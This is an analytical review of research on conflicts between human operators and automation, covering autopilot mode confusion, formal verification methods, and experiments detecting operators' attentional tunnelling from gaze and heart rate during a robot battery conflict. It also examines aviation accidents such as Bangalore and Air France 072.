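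They admit that the method may miss conflicts. One reason is that the tokens represent what the pilot knows about the mode, and the analyst must infer opposed goals from that knowledge. In *What the heck is it doing?*, Pizziol and colleagues distinguish conflicts of knowledge from conflicts between contradictory goals, and study the former. At Nagoya, the captain twice identified the go-around mode correctly. A token for his knowledge would have matched the autopilot's, and the net would have shown no conflict while the first officer pushed against the trim.

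The net can also flag a conflict of knowledge that isn't an intent conflict, because the dead transitions look the same in both cases. An autopilot that has disconnected has no target, so it doesn't oppose the pilot, even if the pilot doesn't know it has disconnected. The unwanted climb is an intent conflict because the autopilot is climbing towards traffic that the pilot needs to stay clear of, even if the pilot knows about the climb.

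### Checking the autopilot against a pilot's beliefs

A pilot may notice every signal and still misunderstand how the autopilot works. Rushby (2002) looked for such conflicts in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*. He described the autopilot and the pilot's mental model as two state machines, which list the possible states and the events that lead from one to another. He then used *model checking*, in which a program runs both machines through every possible sequence of events and stops whenever they disagree.

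His example came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators. One captain, cleared to climb to 5,000 feet, set that height, which armed the autopilot to level off there. Near 4,000 feet, the autopilot switched to a mode that controls the levelling-off, which disarmed the original setting. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. That put the autopilot back in a climbing mode, but with no height at which to stop. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," he said, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

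Rushby represented the pilot's belief with a single yes-or-no variable for whether the aircraft would stop at the chosen height. In reality it would stop if the height capture was armed or the autopilot was already levelling off. The program had to check that belief and reality always agreed, and it found this sequence in 0.24 seconds:

| Event | Autopilot's mode | Capture armed? | Will it stop? | Pilot's belief |
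|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | climb | no | no | no |
| Pilot arms the capture | climb | yes | yes | yes |
| Aircraft nears the height | levelling off | no | yes | yes |
| Pilot selects a rate of climb | climb | no | no | yes |

The hidden change in the third row does no harm by itself, because the aircraft will still stop. The conflict begins when the pilot makes an input that was safe before the change.

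Rushby also used the check to test repairs. Two other researchers had proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reached its target height. When Rushby made this change, the program found that choosing to hold the current height now disarmed the capture, which the pilot would not expect. After he corrected that, the program found another problem. Pressing the capture button a second time while the aircraft was levelling off disarmed the capture but did not stop the levelling-off.

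Rushby's final repair made the autopilot ignore the button in that mode, and the program found no more errors. But Pizziol and colleagues list an input with no effect as a bad design. The repair passed because Rushby's imaginary pilot also knew that the button did nothing. If the pilot had expected the button to work, the check would have failed.

Pizziol and colleagues object that Rushby's approach depends on assumptions about what pilots believe, but their own approach does too, since it assumes that pilots know the autopilot's logic perfectly. Rushby's at least makes the assumed belief explicit, so an analyst can replace it with another. For instance, he suggests checking the mental model of pilots trained on one Airbus type against a different type. He also uses a single condition for agreement, which shows that comparing the pilot and the automation directly is feasible in a small system,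 although the number of conditions would grow with the number of modes.

Rushby also simulated a forgetful pilot by letting the pilot's belief flip at random. The design still passed if a light showed whether the capture was armed and the pilot checked it before every action. Real pilots are less reliable. In the simulator study, a red number on the main display did not alert seven of the nine pilots whose aircraft began to climb. Rushby acknowledges that his approach covers only a small part of human thinking and leaves out excessive demands on attention, which those pilots reported.

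He did not know whether his model matched the real autopilot, and he used it to find errors rather than prove their absence. Experiments show how real crews behave but can cover only a few scenarios, while model checking covers every sequence of events but uses a very simple model of the pilot. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines model checking with simulated agents to get some of the benefits of both.

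### Recent work on the human side of the model

Some newer research tries to replace the hand-written pilot model with one that behaves more like a human. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) starts from ACT-R, a simulation of human perception, thought and action that runs in steps of about 50 milliseconds. A learning algorithm queries the simulation and builds a small state machine that behaves roughly like it. A second program treats this state machine as an opponent in a game and looks for a strategy that keeps the automation safe whatever the simulated human does.

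If no strategy exists, the designers refine the human model or give the automation more actions. Hajnorouzi and colleagues tried the method on a simplified driving scenario but have not yet applied the loop that corrects the learned human model. The method's safety guarantee holds only to the extent that people behave like the model.

*Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a formal model of a pilot and an automated system, built on the assumption that the pilot always responds to an alert about an unreliable sensor. When the pilot in the model could fail to respond, the system violated two of its requirements. Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond failed in a similar way in the 737 MAX accidents.

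Analysts can also search for conflicts without a program that explores every state. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) treats both people and machines as controllers. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies STPA to a medical robot, explains the method. Analysts ask when it would be dangerous for a controller to give an action wrongly, omit it, mistime it, or stop it too soon or too late. They then look for possible causes, including false beliefs. Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023) adapted STPA to mode confusion in *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*.

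In *The Use of System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on Novel Tiltrotor Aircraft*, Basnight (2025) applied STPA to aircraft whose rotors tilt between helicopter and aeroplane flight. Pilots usually train on either helicopters or aeroplanes and may bring the wrong mental model to a tiltrotor. Before analysing a new design, she examined two MV-22B Osprey accidents to see how control between people and machines had broken down. STPA can include goals, training and organisations that a Petri net leaves out, but it depends more heavily on what the analysts think to ask.

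### From the drawing board to the flight

Detecting a conflict during a flight is harder, because the detector has to estimate what a particular pilot has noticed and wants. In 2005, Dehais and colleagues proposed using a Petri net to predict both the aircraft's movement and the crew's next actions. If the autopilot disconnected because of overspeed, for example, the system predicted that the crew would slow down and switch it back on. If they had not done so when a timer ran out, or if the aircraft's settings matched none of the predicted states, the system reported a conflict. Dehais and colleagues had not yet tested it with pilots.

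By 2014, Pizziol and colleagues were working on a net that allowed for uncertainty about the pilot. After an automatic change, the pilot's token could be in the new mode, in the old one if the pilot had missed the signal, or in another if the pilot had misread it. A later mistake by the pilot would help to show which signal they had missed. This version also needed more development before it could be tested in real time.

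Thomas, Kwon and Landry (2015) of Purdue University looked for evidence in flight data. In *Identifying Mode Confusion in Recorded Aircraft Data*, they induced mode confusion in simulated landing approaches and found that pilots responded with inputs that opposed the automation's goal. This links mode confusion to the conflict markers in the earlier cases, though the researchers concluded that a generally accepted marker would need more experiments.

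Lyu's Purdue thesis, *Fight deck human-automation mode confusion detection*, describes a detector that reports mode confusion when the pilot's intention differs from the automation's. Lyu inferred the pilot's intention by comparing the target value the pilot had set with the aircraft's current state, and inferred the automation's intention with a hidden Markov model. This kind of model treats a system as moving between states that can't be observed, and estimates the most likely ones from measurements that depend on them. Lyu's version learned its settings from flight data and used fuzzy logic, which lets a measurement belong partly to several categories.

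This comes closer to detecting opposed goals than the Petri net does, but it has two weaknesses. In the NASA simulator, the captain and the autopilot both appeared to have the goal of climbing until the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, so Lyu's comparison would find a difference only after that. Rushby's check found the flaw before any flight. At Strasbourg, the crew had entered the wrong target themselves, so an intention inferred from that target would have matched the automation's goal throughout the descent.

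A broader record of the crew's actions might help with the second weakness. *Aircraft Pilot Intention Recognition for Advanced Cockpit Assistance Systems* describes a European project that trained a hidden Markov model on pilots' interactions with cockpit systems in a simulator to infer their most probable intentions. If a crew's other actions suited a gentle descent but the target they entered did not, the model could in principle detect the mismatch.

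Monitors that don't try to infer intentions are closer to practical use. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes software that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center and warned of potentially dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. Engineers also proved that the monitors' generated code matched its specification. The early warning gives the operator time to prevent the change. However, someone has to decide in advance which changes are dangerous, and the monitor can't detect whether the operator has understood the warning.

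## A remote robot and its operator: detecting conflict from the operator's gaze and heart rate

An operator's gaze and heart rate may show that they have missed a warning. To look for such signs, Dehais, Causse and colleagues staged a conflict between a person and a real ground robot and recorded the person's gaze and heart rate (*Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*, 2012).

### One robot, two destinations

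The robot drove outdoors at ISAE, an aeronautics and space institute in Toulouse. Its operator sat in a closed room and saw the site only through the robot's camera. In supervised mode the robot followed a route by itself, but the operator could take over by moving a joystick and keep control until they released it. In manual mode the operator did all the driving.

In each four-minute mission, the robot drove to a search area, looked for a target and then asked the operator to take over. The target was a black metal panel with "OK" on one side and "KO" on the other, and the operator had to bring the camera within 1.5 metres to read the letters. Meanwhile, an experimenter sent a low-battery signal. The robot switched to supervised mode and headed for base by the shortest route, while the operator still wanted to read the target.

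Three signs on the screen showed the change: the battery icon turned from green to orange with "Low battery" below it, the mode display flashed "Supervised" twice, and the mission display changed from "Search target" to "Back to base". The 13 participants were French defence staff who had operated robots before. The researchers had explained these signs to them, given them one practice run with the failure, and told them to let the robot return to base immediately if it happened.

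Nine of the 13 operators kept trying to identify the target. Whenever they let go of the joystick, the robot rolled away, and they took over again to drive it back. All nine said afterwards that the robot's behaviour had surprised them but that they had not noticed the low battery or the other changes on the screen. According to the eye tracker, none of the nine looked at the battery icon during the conflict, which lasted about 50 seconds, while the four who let the robot go all did.

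This was an unseen transition, as described in the previous section. Most of the nine would probably have let the robot go if they had known about the battery, so the dispute was mainly about a fact, by the first section's test. But they and the robot were working towards opposite goals until they found out.

### Why the struggle has no natural end

Tessier and Dehais describe such struggles by how much authority each agent has over a shared resource, in this case the robot's steering. An agent with *access* can use the resource but has to wait for the other to release it. An agent with *pre-emption* can take it from the other at any time. Once an agent with *guaranteed control* has the resource, the other cannot take it back. Authority is relative, so one agent can gain it only if the other loses it.

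| Operator's authority | Robot's authority | What happens when both need to steer |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Access | Whichever is steering keeps control until it lets go |
| Pre-emption | Access | The operator can interrupt the robot, but the robot has to wait |
| Access | Pre-emption | The robot can interrupt the operator, but the operator has to wait |
| Pre-emption | Pre-emption | Each can interrupt the other, any number of times |
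| Guaranteed control | None | The robot cannot steer, even if the operator is not steering |

Tessier and Dehais place the battery conflict in the fourth row. It can go on forever because each takeover creates the condition for the next. In simplified form, each side follows one rule. The robot takes control whenever its battery is low and it is not heading for base. The operator takes control whenever the target is still unread and the robot is moving away from it. If the operator is steering, the robot is not heading for base, so the robot takes control. It then moves away from the target, so the operator takes control again. The cycle stops only if one side reaches its goal, gives it up or can no longer interrupt, or if the battery runs out.

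The experiment fits this row imperfectly because, after its initial switch to supervised mode, the robot moved off only when the operator released the joystick. An operator who never let go could therefore have kept control. In practice, most participants let go and took over repeatedly.

The operator and the automation take turns steering, so a measure of opposed forces would read zero throughout, but a log of who was steering would show the conflict.

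Giving one side guaranteed control would end the cycle, but it could leave the wrong side in charge. If the automation had guaranteed control and the battery sensor were faulty, the operator could not stop a pointless retreat. An operator with guaranteed control could miss the warning and strand the robot. In 2010, *Authority management in human-robot systems* proposed a controller that reallocates authority when a conflict occurs. This avoids deciding in advance which side prevails, but the controller still needs some basis for choosing between them.

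### Attention fixed on one display

The nine participants who missed the signs showed *attentional tunnelling*. Regis, Dehais and colleagues (2012), in *Ocular metrics for detecting attentional tunnelling*, use a definition by the psychologist Christopher Wickens. Someone is tunnelling if they keep their attention on one source of information, explanation or goal for longer than is optimal, given the expected harm from what they neglect. Tessier and Dehais cite a BEA report that attributes more than 40 per cent of casualties in light-aircraft crashes to tunnelling.

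By this definition, staring at one display is tunnelling only when something more important is happening elsewhere. An operator has to watch the video closely to read the target, and that alone doesn't count. An eye tracker can measure the staring, but someone has to judge what is more important.

The table compares the two groups of participants after the battery signal. The researchers divided the screen into eight areas and counted everything outside them as a ninth.

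| Measurement during the conflict | Nine who kept steering | Four who let the robot go |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate above resting level | 16.8 beats per minute | 3.2 beats per minute |
| Share of viewing time on the video | 95.4% | 82.1% |
| Number of areas looked at | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| Rate of switching between areas | Fell | Rose sharply |

These differences are large, but Dehais and colleagues did not test them statistically because four people were too few. They tested only how the nine changed during the mission. Some of the gap also arose because the nine were still steering by video, which takes effort and keeps the eyes on the video, while the four had handed over the driving and could look around.

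In every phase before the battery signal, the four had also spent less time on the video than the others and looked at more areas. Their heart rates had been lower during the search and the identification. Dehais and colleagues suggest that such habits could predict who will tunnel.

This makes it harder to accept their main conclusion, that the conflict caused the tunnelling. The nine had been spending more and more time on the video since the start of the mission. They may have missed the three signs because they were already concentrating on the video, in which case tunnelling helped to cause the conflict. Tessier and Dehais describe a vicious circle that allows for both. A conflict narrows the operator's attention, so the operator misses information, misunderstands the situation and is surprised again by the machine's next move.

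### Combining five measurements into one alert

Pizziol, Dehais and Tessier (2011), in *Towards human operator 'state' assessment*, combined gaze and heart rate into a single estimate of tunnelling. It uses five measurements:

- the share of time spent on the video
- the number of areas looked at within a set period
- the number of switches between areas in that period
- heart rate
- the variation in heart rate.

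The three gaze measurements produce a focus score, and the two heart measurements produce a cardiac stress score. A final step combines the two scores into a tunnelling score. The rules for computing the scores use fuzzy logic, as Lyu's mode-confusion detector did.

In a made-up example, spending 90 per cent of the time on the video counts as "high" to a degree of 0.8, and looking at only two areas counts as "few" to a degree of 0.6. A rule that requires both would commonly take the lower value, so focus is high to a degree of 0.6. If cardiac stress is high to a degree of 0.7, a similar rule combining focus and stress gives a tunnelling score of 0.6. Experts can write such rules without thousands of recordings to learn from, but the result depends on where they draw the boundaries.

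Tessier and Dehais illustrate the method with two participants whom the experimenters had already classified. For the participant who never understood the conflict, the alert rose from low to high during manual steering and stayed high for the rest of the mission. For the participant who noticed it, the alert also rose to high during manual steering and was still high after the conflict began. It fell to medium about five seconds after the conflict ended, and to low about five seconds after that.

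Both results agree with the experimenters' classification, but only because the alert eventually fell for one participant. When the robot turned for home, the alert was high for both, so a system acting on it then would have treated them the same way. The alert had also gone to high before any conflict began, so it was detecting concentration on a difficult task. On this evidence, it could confirm that an operator had recovered, but it would give poor warning of who was about to miss something.

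Two participants can't establish a detection rate. That would require results for everyone who tunnelled and everyone who didn't, preferably from people whose recordings were not used to develop the rules. Even 13 participants would be too few. If the method had correctly identified all nine who tunnelled, a 95 per cent confidence interval for its detection rate would still extend down to about 66 per cent. The four who did not tunnel would provide very little information about the false-alarm rate.

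### Eye movements without a map of the screen

The areas on the screen are specific to this robot, so a detector based on them would need the areas redefined for every other machine. Regis and colleagues tried to avoid this by using only eye movements. Their algorithm classified each moment as a blink, a rapid jump (a *saccade*) or one of three kinds of *fixation*, in which the gaze rests in one place. They treated fixations under 240 milliseconds as too short for detailed processing, those over 320 milliseconds as deliberate reading, and those in between as undetermined.

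Regis and colleagues compared 11 participants from an ordinary version of the battery experiment with 11 who had been helped by a message about the robot's behaviour. During the conflict, eye speed was lower in the group without help, and the groups also differed in short fixations and fixations in the undetermined band. The groups did not differ significantly in the time spent on saccades or in the ratio of fixations to saccades. The researchers infer that the saccades in the group with help covered greater distances.

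However, the measurements separated people who saw the message from people who didn't, which is not quite the same as separating people who tunnelled from people who were alert. The help blanked part of the screen and then showed text there, which would change anyone's eye movements, even if they had not been tunnelling. About a third of the group without help also noticed the battery failure.

### Taking the video away

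If the operator doesn't look at alarms, adding another may not help. In 2003, Dehais, Tessier and Chaudron proposed in *GHOST* to track what a pilot does, detect conflicts with what matters for the flight, and then send a *countermeasure*. This countermeasure briefly removes the information the operator is focused on and replaces it with an explanation.

Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011), in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, tried this with the robot. When the battery signal arrived, the video went blank for one second, and then a message explaining the robot's behaviour appeared in its place for three seconds. The video then returned with the message overlaid for another three seconds. The robot stood still throughout.

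Nine of the 11 participants looked away from the video area during the blank second, before the message appeared. Five looked first at the battery display, three at the mission display and one at the map. All 11 noticed the battery failure and understood what the robot was doing, and ten let it go back to base. The other participant believed the battery would last and kept trying to identify the target until the experiment ended 50 seconds later.

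Tessier and Dehais give slightly different numbers. In their account, nine participants gave control back immediately, and two understood the conflict but thought they had time to continue. The difference may be due to one participant who hesitated before giving control back, but neither account confirms this.

Either way, the message resolved most of the conflicts by supplying a missing fact. The people who continued disagreed with the robot over how much time was left or how much risk the target was worth, which no message about the robot's destination could resolve. Dehais and colleagues report a similar result from an earlier flight simulator study, in which two of 13 pilots who received a countermeasure knowingly continued a dangerous landing.

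### How strong is the comparison?

Dehais, Causse and Tremblay report randomly assigning 23 people to two groups. Eight of the 12 people in the control group, which received no countermeasure, kept trying to identify the target, compared with one of the 11 who received the countermeasure. A Fisher's exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.009. Tessier and Dehais report that two people in the countermeasure group continued, which raises the p-value to about 0.04. The effect is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain.

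The control group probably consists of the same people as the 13-person study, minus one. The averages imply that the 13 participants looked at 59 areas in total during the conflict and the 12 controls at 56, which fits the removal of one person who looked at three. The averages for heart rate and time on the video fit too. So "nine of 13" and "eight of 12" are probably one result reported in two papers and should not count as independent confirmation. Tessier and Dehais also call the test of the countermeasure a "second experiment", so the controls may have taken part earlier. If they did, the comparison is weaker than a randomised one.

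The countermeasure removed the video, explained the robot's behaviour and stopped the robot. The control group had none of these, so the experiment can't show which of them worked. The quick glances during the blank second suggest that removing the video helped free people's attention. But a message on top of the working video might have been enough, and a third group could have tested this.

The experimenters also sent the countermeasure at the same moment as the battery signal, without waiting for a detector, so the study doesn't show that a system can recognise tunnelling and choose the right moment to interrupt. Dehais and colleagues thought gaze was the more promising trigger because it shows both when attention has narrowed and where. They considered heart rate useful mainly after the event, since it also responds to emotion, varies widely between people and is hard to interpret over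 short periods.

### What the operator can't see meanwhile

The robot could safely stand still while its operator saw no video. A car travelling at 72 km/h would cover 80 metres during the four seconds without a picture, and an aircraft close to the ground could not stop. Dehais and colleagues recommend the technique only for serious hazards, such as an imminent collision, and only after ordinary alerts have failed. They consider it safer on a head-up display, which projects information into the pilot's forward view, because the pilot can find the same information elsewhere in the cockpit.

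The machine may also be wrong. In the experiment, according to the instructions, the robot was always right to go home. If MCAS had been able to blank a display and show a warning that the aircraft was close to a stall, it would have replaced useful information with a false statement. A safer message would also give the evidence for the machine's action, such as the battery reading, so that the operator could check it.

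Tessier and Dehais suggest research into ways to influence operators without disturbing them, including "subliminal" guidance. This would avoid interrupting them, but operators could hardly question an influence they were unaware of. An obvious interruption seems preferable when the operator might be right.

### From the laboratory to ordinary work

The robot drove outdoors, but the operator worked under laboratory conditions, sitting still with electrodes on their chest and an eye tracker on their head, and the researchers knew exactly when the conflict would begin. In ordinary work, physical effort, bad news or coffee can raise the heart rate, and hours may pass without a conflict. A detector whose false-alarm rate is tolerable in a four-minute mission could interrupt an operator many times in a shift.

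Later work has continued along both lines. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022) uses information about a remote operator's state to help decide when control should pass between the operator and an AI agent. Researchers at ISAE-SUPAERO, as the Toulouse institute is now called, published a paper in 2020 on "Red Alert", another countermeasure for attentional tunnelling.

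More recent studies also record pupil size and the brain's electrical activity, and some use methods that learn stress patterns without people's own ratings. But these studies estimate workload or stress in set tasks or in simulated driving and flight, so they provide weaker evidence about conflict in the field. An operator can be stressed while agreeing with the automation, or calmly oppose it, like the participant who thought the battery would last.

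For a robot like the one in Toulouse, it would be better to start with the control log. Repeated takeovers while the robot is returning home show directly that the operator and the automation have opposite goals, and detecting them requires no electrodes. Gaze could then help explain the conflict. An operator who hasn't looked at the battery icon since it changed has probably missed the warning, while one who has looked and keeps steering may have a reason. All 13 participants fit the first description, but this comes from looking back at their data. A glance also doesn't prove that someone understood what they saw.

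## Making each side's intention visible to the other

Detectors that use force, takeovers or gaze have to infer what operators want from what they do, and operators have to infer the automation's goals from its behavior. Each side could more directly show the other its goal. Charles Billings, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, made this a requirement for aircraft automation.

### Billings's requirement

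*Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) responded to a complaint from the American airlines' trade association that the industry had no scientifically based philosophy for dividing tasks between pilot and machine. Billings added that automation was contributing to a new class of accidents. In some of these, including the 1990 crash of an Indian Airlines A320 at Bangalore, the automation worked as designed but in a mode that was unsafe in the circumstances.

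He proposed a chain of principles, which Sidney Dekker later restated for air traffic controllers in the magazine HindSight. Controllers are responsible for keeping aircraft apart, so they must remain in command of the traffic. To do that, they must take an active part, know what is going on and be able to monitor the automation, which must be predictable. The automation must also be able to monitor them. Finally, every intelligent system, human or automated, must know the intent of the others.

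The last principle makes the monitoring possible. Someone who sees an aircraft descending at 3,000 feet per minute can't tell whether this is a mistake without knowing where it is meant to go. The operator therefore needs to know the automation's target as well as its current action.

Making the pilot's intentions visible to the machine is harder. A machine that monitors a pilot can't distinguish a slip from a deliberate choice without information about what the pilot is trying to do. According to Billings, the MD-11, then a new airliner, already tried to infer its pilots' intentions in some phases of flight and adjusted aircraft and engine settings to match the recommended procedure. This helps when pilots intend to follow the procedure, but a pilot with a good reason to depart from it could end up working against the aircraft.

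In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004), Klein, Woods and colleagues similarly call for *mutual predictability*, because people who work together rely on being able to predict each other. A summary by the US National Academies lists mutual predictability alongside common ground and the ability to redirect one another.

Predicting what a system will do is different from knowing its goal. A smart home that turns off a lamp at ten every night is predictable even if nobody knows why it does so. A robot arm that has just revised its objective may have a clear purpose, but the person beside it may be unable to predict its next movement. Knowing the goal is more useful in an intent conflict because it shows whether the opposition will continue, though predictability is more useful for avoiding a collision in the next second.

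### Mode displays

A mode display shows the automation's current mode, usually as a few abbreviations on the pilot's main screen. It can reveal a conflict that began when the automation changed mode or the pilot selected the wrong one. It fails if the pilot doesn't look at it, or reads it without working out what the mode means for the aircraft.

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tested how well pilots use these displays in an eye-tracking study published in 2007. Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a one-hour scenario with difficult automation-related events in a full-mission simulator. The researchers also recorded the pilots' actions and assessed their understanding of the automation. The pilots monitored basic flight values much more than the automation's settings. They often failed to check the modes they had selected and to notice when the automation changed mode.

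The researchers chose challenging events, so the results don't show how often pilots miss mode changes on an ordinary flight. But these were airline pilots with experience of the aircraft type. Inexperience is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason most of the light-aircraft pilots in Pizziol and colleagues' study missed a red number on their display.

The pilots' habit is also understandable, because height and speed show directly whether the flight is going well, and on most flights the mode display only confirms it. But the mode display can show a change of target before the aircraft has moved far towards the new one, so a pilot who watches only height and speed will discover the conflict later.

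Making pilots look more often would solve only part of the problem. In *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, Mumaw and Billman cite the 2007 study as evidence that pilots can look at an indication without becoming aware of it or understanding it. They add that an operator may also be aware of information they have not looked at directly. A machine that used gaze to check whether the pilot had received its message could therefore count the message as received when the pilot had not understood it, or as missed when the pilot was aware of it.

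### Previews and consent

A preview shows what the automation will do next, for example by drawing the planned path on a map, so the operator can object before the two sides start working against each other. In *management by consent*, the automation proposes an action and waits for approval, much as the machine in the off-switch game announces an action and waits.

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, studied whether pilots can give informed consent. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descent scenarios while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control). Every scenario contained a different conflict. In some, the clearance itself contained incompatible goals, and in others the automation implemented a sound clearance inappropriately.

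The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so allowed actions that they should have stopped. They did worst on conflicts in how the automation implemented the clearance. This result is more worrying for intent conflicts, because in these cases the automation was about to do something other than what the people had asked for. A careful pilot can find incompatible goals in the controller's instructions by reading the clearance, but to detect a faulty implementation, the pilot has to work out what the automation should do and compare this with what it proposes.

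The study used eight particular conflicts, so the difference between the two types may partly reflect the choice of examples. Since every descent contained a conflict, the study also can't show how often pilots would reject a sound proposal. Pilots who met one conflict after another may have become more suspicious than they would be at work, in which case the results would underestimate the problem.

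In an earlier conference paper, *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999), Olson and Sarter list the factors they tested. One was whether the display was graphic or text. Another was "data link gating", in which a clearance sent as digital data can go directly into the aircraft's computer. Gating saves typing but removes a step at which the pilot would have had to think about each value.

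Consent can also hide a conflict from later investigators. Suppose one proposal in 50 contains something the pilot doesn't want, and the pilot notices half of these. Over 1,000 proposals, the automation would carry out ten unwanted actions, all logged as approved by the pilot.

### Controls that move and messages that explain

Some automation moves the operator's controls. For example, an autothrottle can push the thrust levers forward as it increases engine power. The pilot can feel this without looking at a display. The movement is most noticeable when the pilot is trying to move the levers the other way, so moving controls are good at revealing when the pilot and the automation are in direct opposition.

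A moving control shows what the automation is doing better than it shows why. The same forward movement of the thrust levers could mean that the aircraft is correcting a small loss of speed or that it has abandoned the landing. The pilot also has to be touching or watching the right control to notice the movement. At Nagoya, the trim wheels turned in a dark cockpit, and Airbus had silenced the warning tone that might have drawn attention to them.

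A message can give the operator the reason for the automation's action, as the short text on the robot operators' screen in Toulouse did. Such a message works best when the conflict is over a fact. It fails if it is wrong, or if the operator already knows the fact and still disagrees.

Automation can also warn the operator of a conflict without acting to resolve it. Billings gives the example of the ground proximity warning system, which alerts pilots when they are flying towards terrain but does not steer the aircraft away. He reports that after airliners began to carry the system in 1975, there was a sharp fall in accidents in which crews flew an aircraft into the ground while it was under control. This is a historical comparison, not an experiment, but it suggests that automation doesn't always need to take control to be useful when its goal conflicts with the pilot's.

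Pilots can come to treat the absence of a message as approval. Billings describes backup alerts so dependable that crews began to use them as their main check. Before two take-off accidents, at Detroit and Dallas, the crews apparently did not check whether their aircraft was correctly configured, and the automatic warning that should have caught the omission was not working. The crews could easily have taken its silence to mean that nothing was wrong.

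### What the operator can tell the machine

The simplest way for an operator to state an intention is to enter a target, such as a height, speed or destination. The automation then has an exact value and doesn't have to infer the intention from a push on the controls. A conflict becomes visible when the new target differs from the one the automation is pursuing. But if the operator enters the wrong value, the automation has wrong information about what the operator intends.

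The Bangalore accident shows how this can happen with two pilots. The BEA included it among the events that led to its 1995 recommendation on pilots' priority over automation. The captain was flying a visual approach by hand with automatic thrust, while an instructor operated the control panel. The captain asked for a descent rate of 700 feet per minute, but for unknown reasons the instructor selected an altitude below the airfield's.

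The automation changed to a mode that keeps the engines at idle during a descent. The captain did not realise this, and the instructor did not announce it clearly. As the captain gradually pulled the nose up to stay on the path, the aircraft lost speed. A protective function eventually commanded a go-around, but the aircraft was already too low. It hit the ground and caught fire, and 92 people died. The crew had given the automation an explicit target, but not the one the pilot at the controls had asked for.

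When the operator has no time to enter a target, the machine can instead sense the force they apply to the controls. It can then detect that someone is resisting its current action but, as in the earlier cases, it can't determine whether they mean to or what final target they want. For example, a pilot who pulls the thrust levers back may want to lose a few knots or to land.

The machine could resolve this ambiguity by asking the operator. If a pilot held the levers at idle during an automatic go-around, a voice could ask, "Land or go around?" The answer would identify the pilot's target, which can't be inferred from the force on the levers. Asking can reveal that the goals really do differ, and it also tells the operator that the machine has detected a contradiction.

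The aircraft keeps moving while the automation waits for the operator to answer its question, so the automation needs a safe default. Continuing to oppose the operator would prolong the conflict, but disengaging could leave the aircraft without automatic speed control. The operator may also miss the question or answer it without thinking, like the pilots who consented to actions they should have stopped. Designers also have to anticipate the relevant choices, since a question that offers only landing and going around doesn't help a pilot who wants to level off.

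### Air France 072: a conflict the pilot could feel

On the night of 12 September 1993, local time, an Air France Boeing 747-400 with 272 people on board was approaching Tahiti. The weather was good and the crew could see the runway. According to BEA's *Report on the accident to the Air France Boeing 747-428 B* (1999), the copilot was flying by hand while the automatic thrust system controlled the speed.

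The system was in a navigation mode that followed a programmed descent path down to the height by which the crew had to either see the runway or go around. The designers expected a crew who could see the runway to have taken manual control by then. So if the mode was still active at that point, the system acted as though the crew could not see the runway and began a go-around.

By leaving the system on, the pilots had therefore unknowingly sent it a message. Neither Boeing's manuals nor Air France's training mentioned this feature. The Boeing and Air France pilots who helped the investigation were qualified on the aircraft but did not know about it either, so the investigators had to ask specialists in Boeing's design office.

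The system would have levelled the aircraft off if the altitude selected on the control panel had been lower than the end of the programmed path. Investigators found it set to 5,600 feet, the go-around altitude for this airport. The crew had presumably entered it in case they needed it later, but the automation began climbing towards it at once. An entered target doesn't show whether the operator wants it now or only as a precaution.

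The table shows how the conflict developed. Some times are approximate.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:04:10 | At 550 feet, the automatic thrust changes mode and engine power begins to rise |
| 21:04:17 | The captain reads out the new mode, and the copilot does not reply |
| 21:04:28 | The captain warns that the aircraft is much too fast |
| 21:04:29 | The copilot pulls the thrust levers back to idle without saying so |
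| 21:04:38 | The copilot says "OK, disconnect", and the captain does not respond |
| 21:04:47 | The lever for engine 1 slips from the copilot's hand and moves forward |
| 21:04:50 | The aircraft touches down at 168 knots |

The copilot held the levers against the automation for about 18 seconds. He later said that he had felt them pushing forward and had wanted to disconnect the automatic thrust, but had not found the button, which was on the levers.

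### Why the opposition did not end the conflict

The aircraft's only specific warning of the contradiction was the effort needed to hold the levers back. The BEA puts this at a few decanewtons, roughly the weight of a few kilograms, and says the copilot overrode the system without difficulty. Because the force was low, he could keep control of the thrust without dealing with the cause of the contradiction. A stiffer lever might have made him stop and think, but it would have been harder to hold.

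He could tell from the force that something was pushing the levers, but not that the automation's goal was to climb away. The new labels on the mode display, "THR REF" and "VNAV SPD", meant that the engines were going to a reference thrust while pitch controlled the speed. They described how the automation was flying, but a pilot had to know the system well to work out that it had begun a go-around. The captain read the labels aloud as procedure required, but said afterwards that he had done so mechanically, without analysing them.

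Each pilot therefore had part of the evidence, as at Nagoya. The captain had read the mode but could not feel the levers, and the copilot felt the force on the levers but did not tell him. The BEA thinks rank may have contributed. The captain, a former director of operations, may not have wanted to interfere, and the copilot may have hesitated to comment to someone much more senior. The captain also had hearing problems, so he may not have heard everything the copilot said.

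The automation had even less information about the pilots. It was designed to continue the go-around until someone disconnected it, and the copilot's pull did not disconnect it. By the test in the first section, this began as a dispute over a fact. The crew could see the runway, and the system was built to go around only when a crew could not see it. But the crew could give the system that information only by disconnecting it, which the copilot failed to do.

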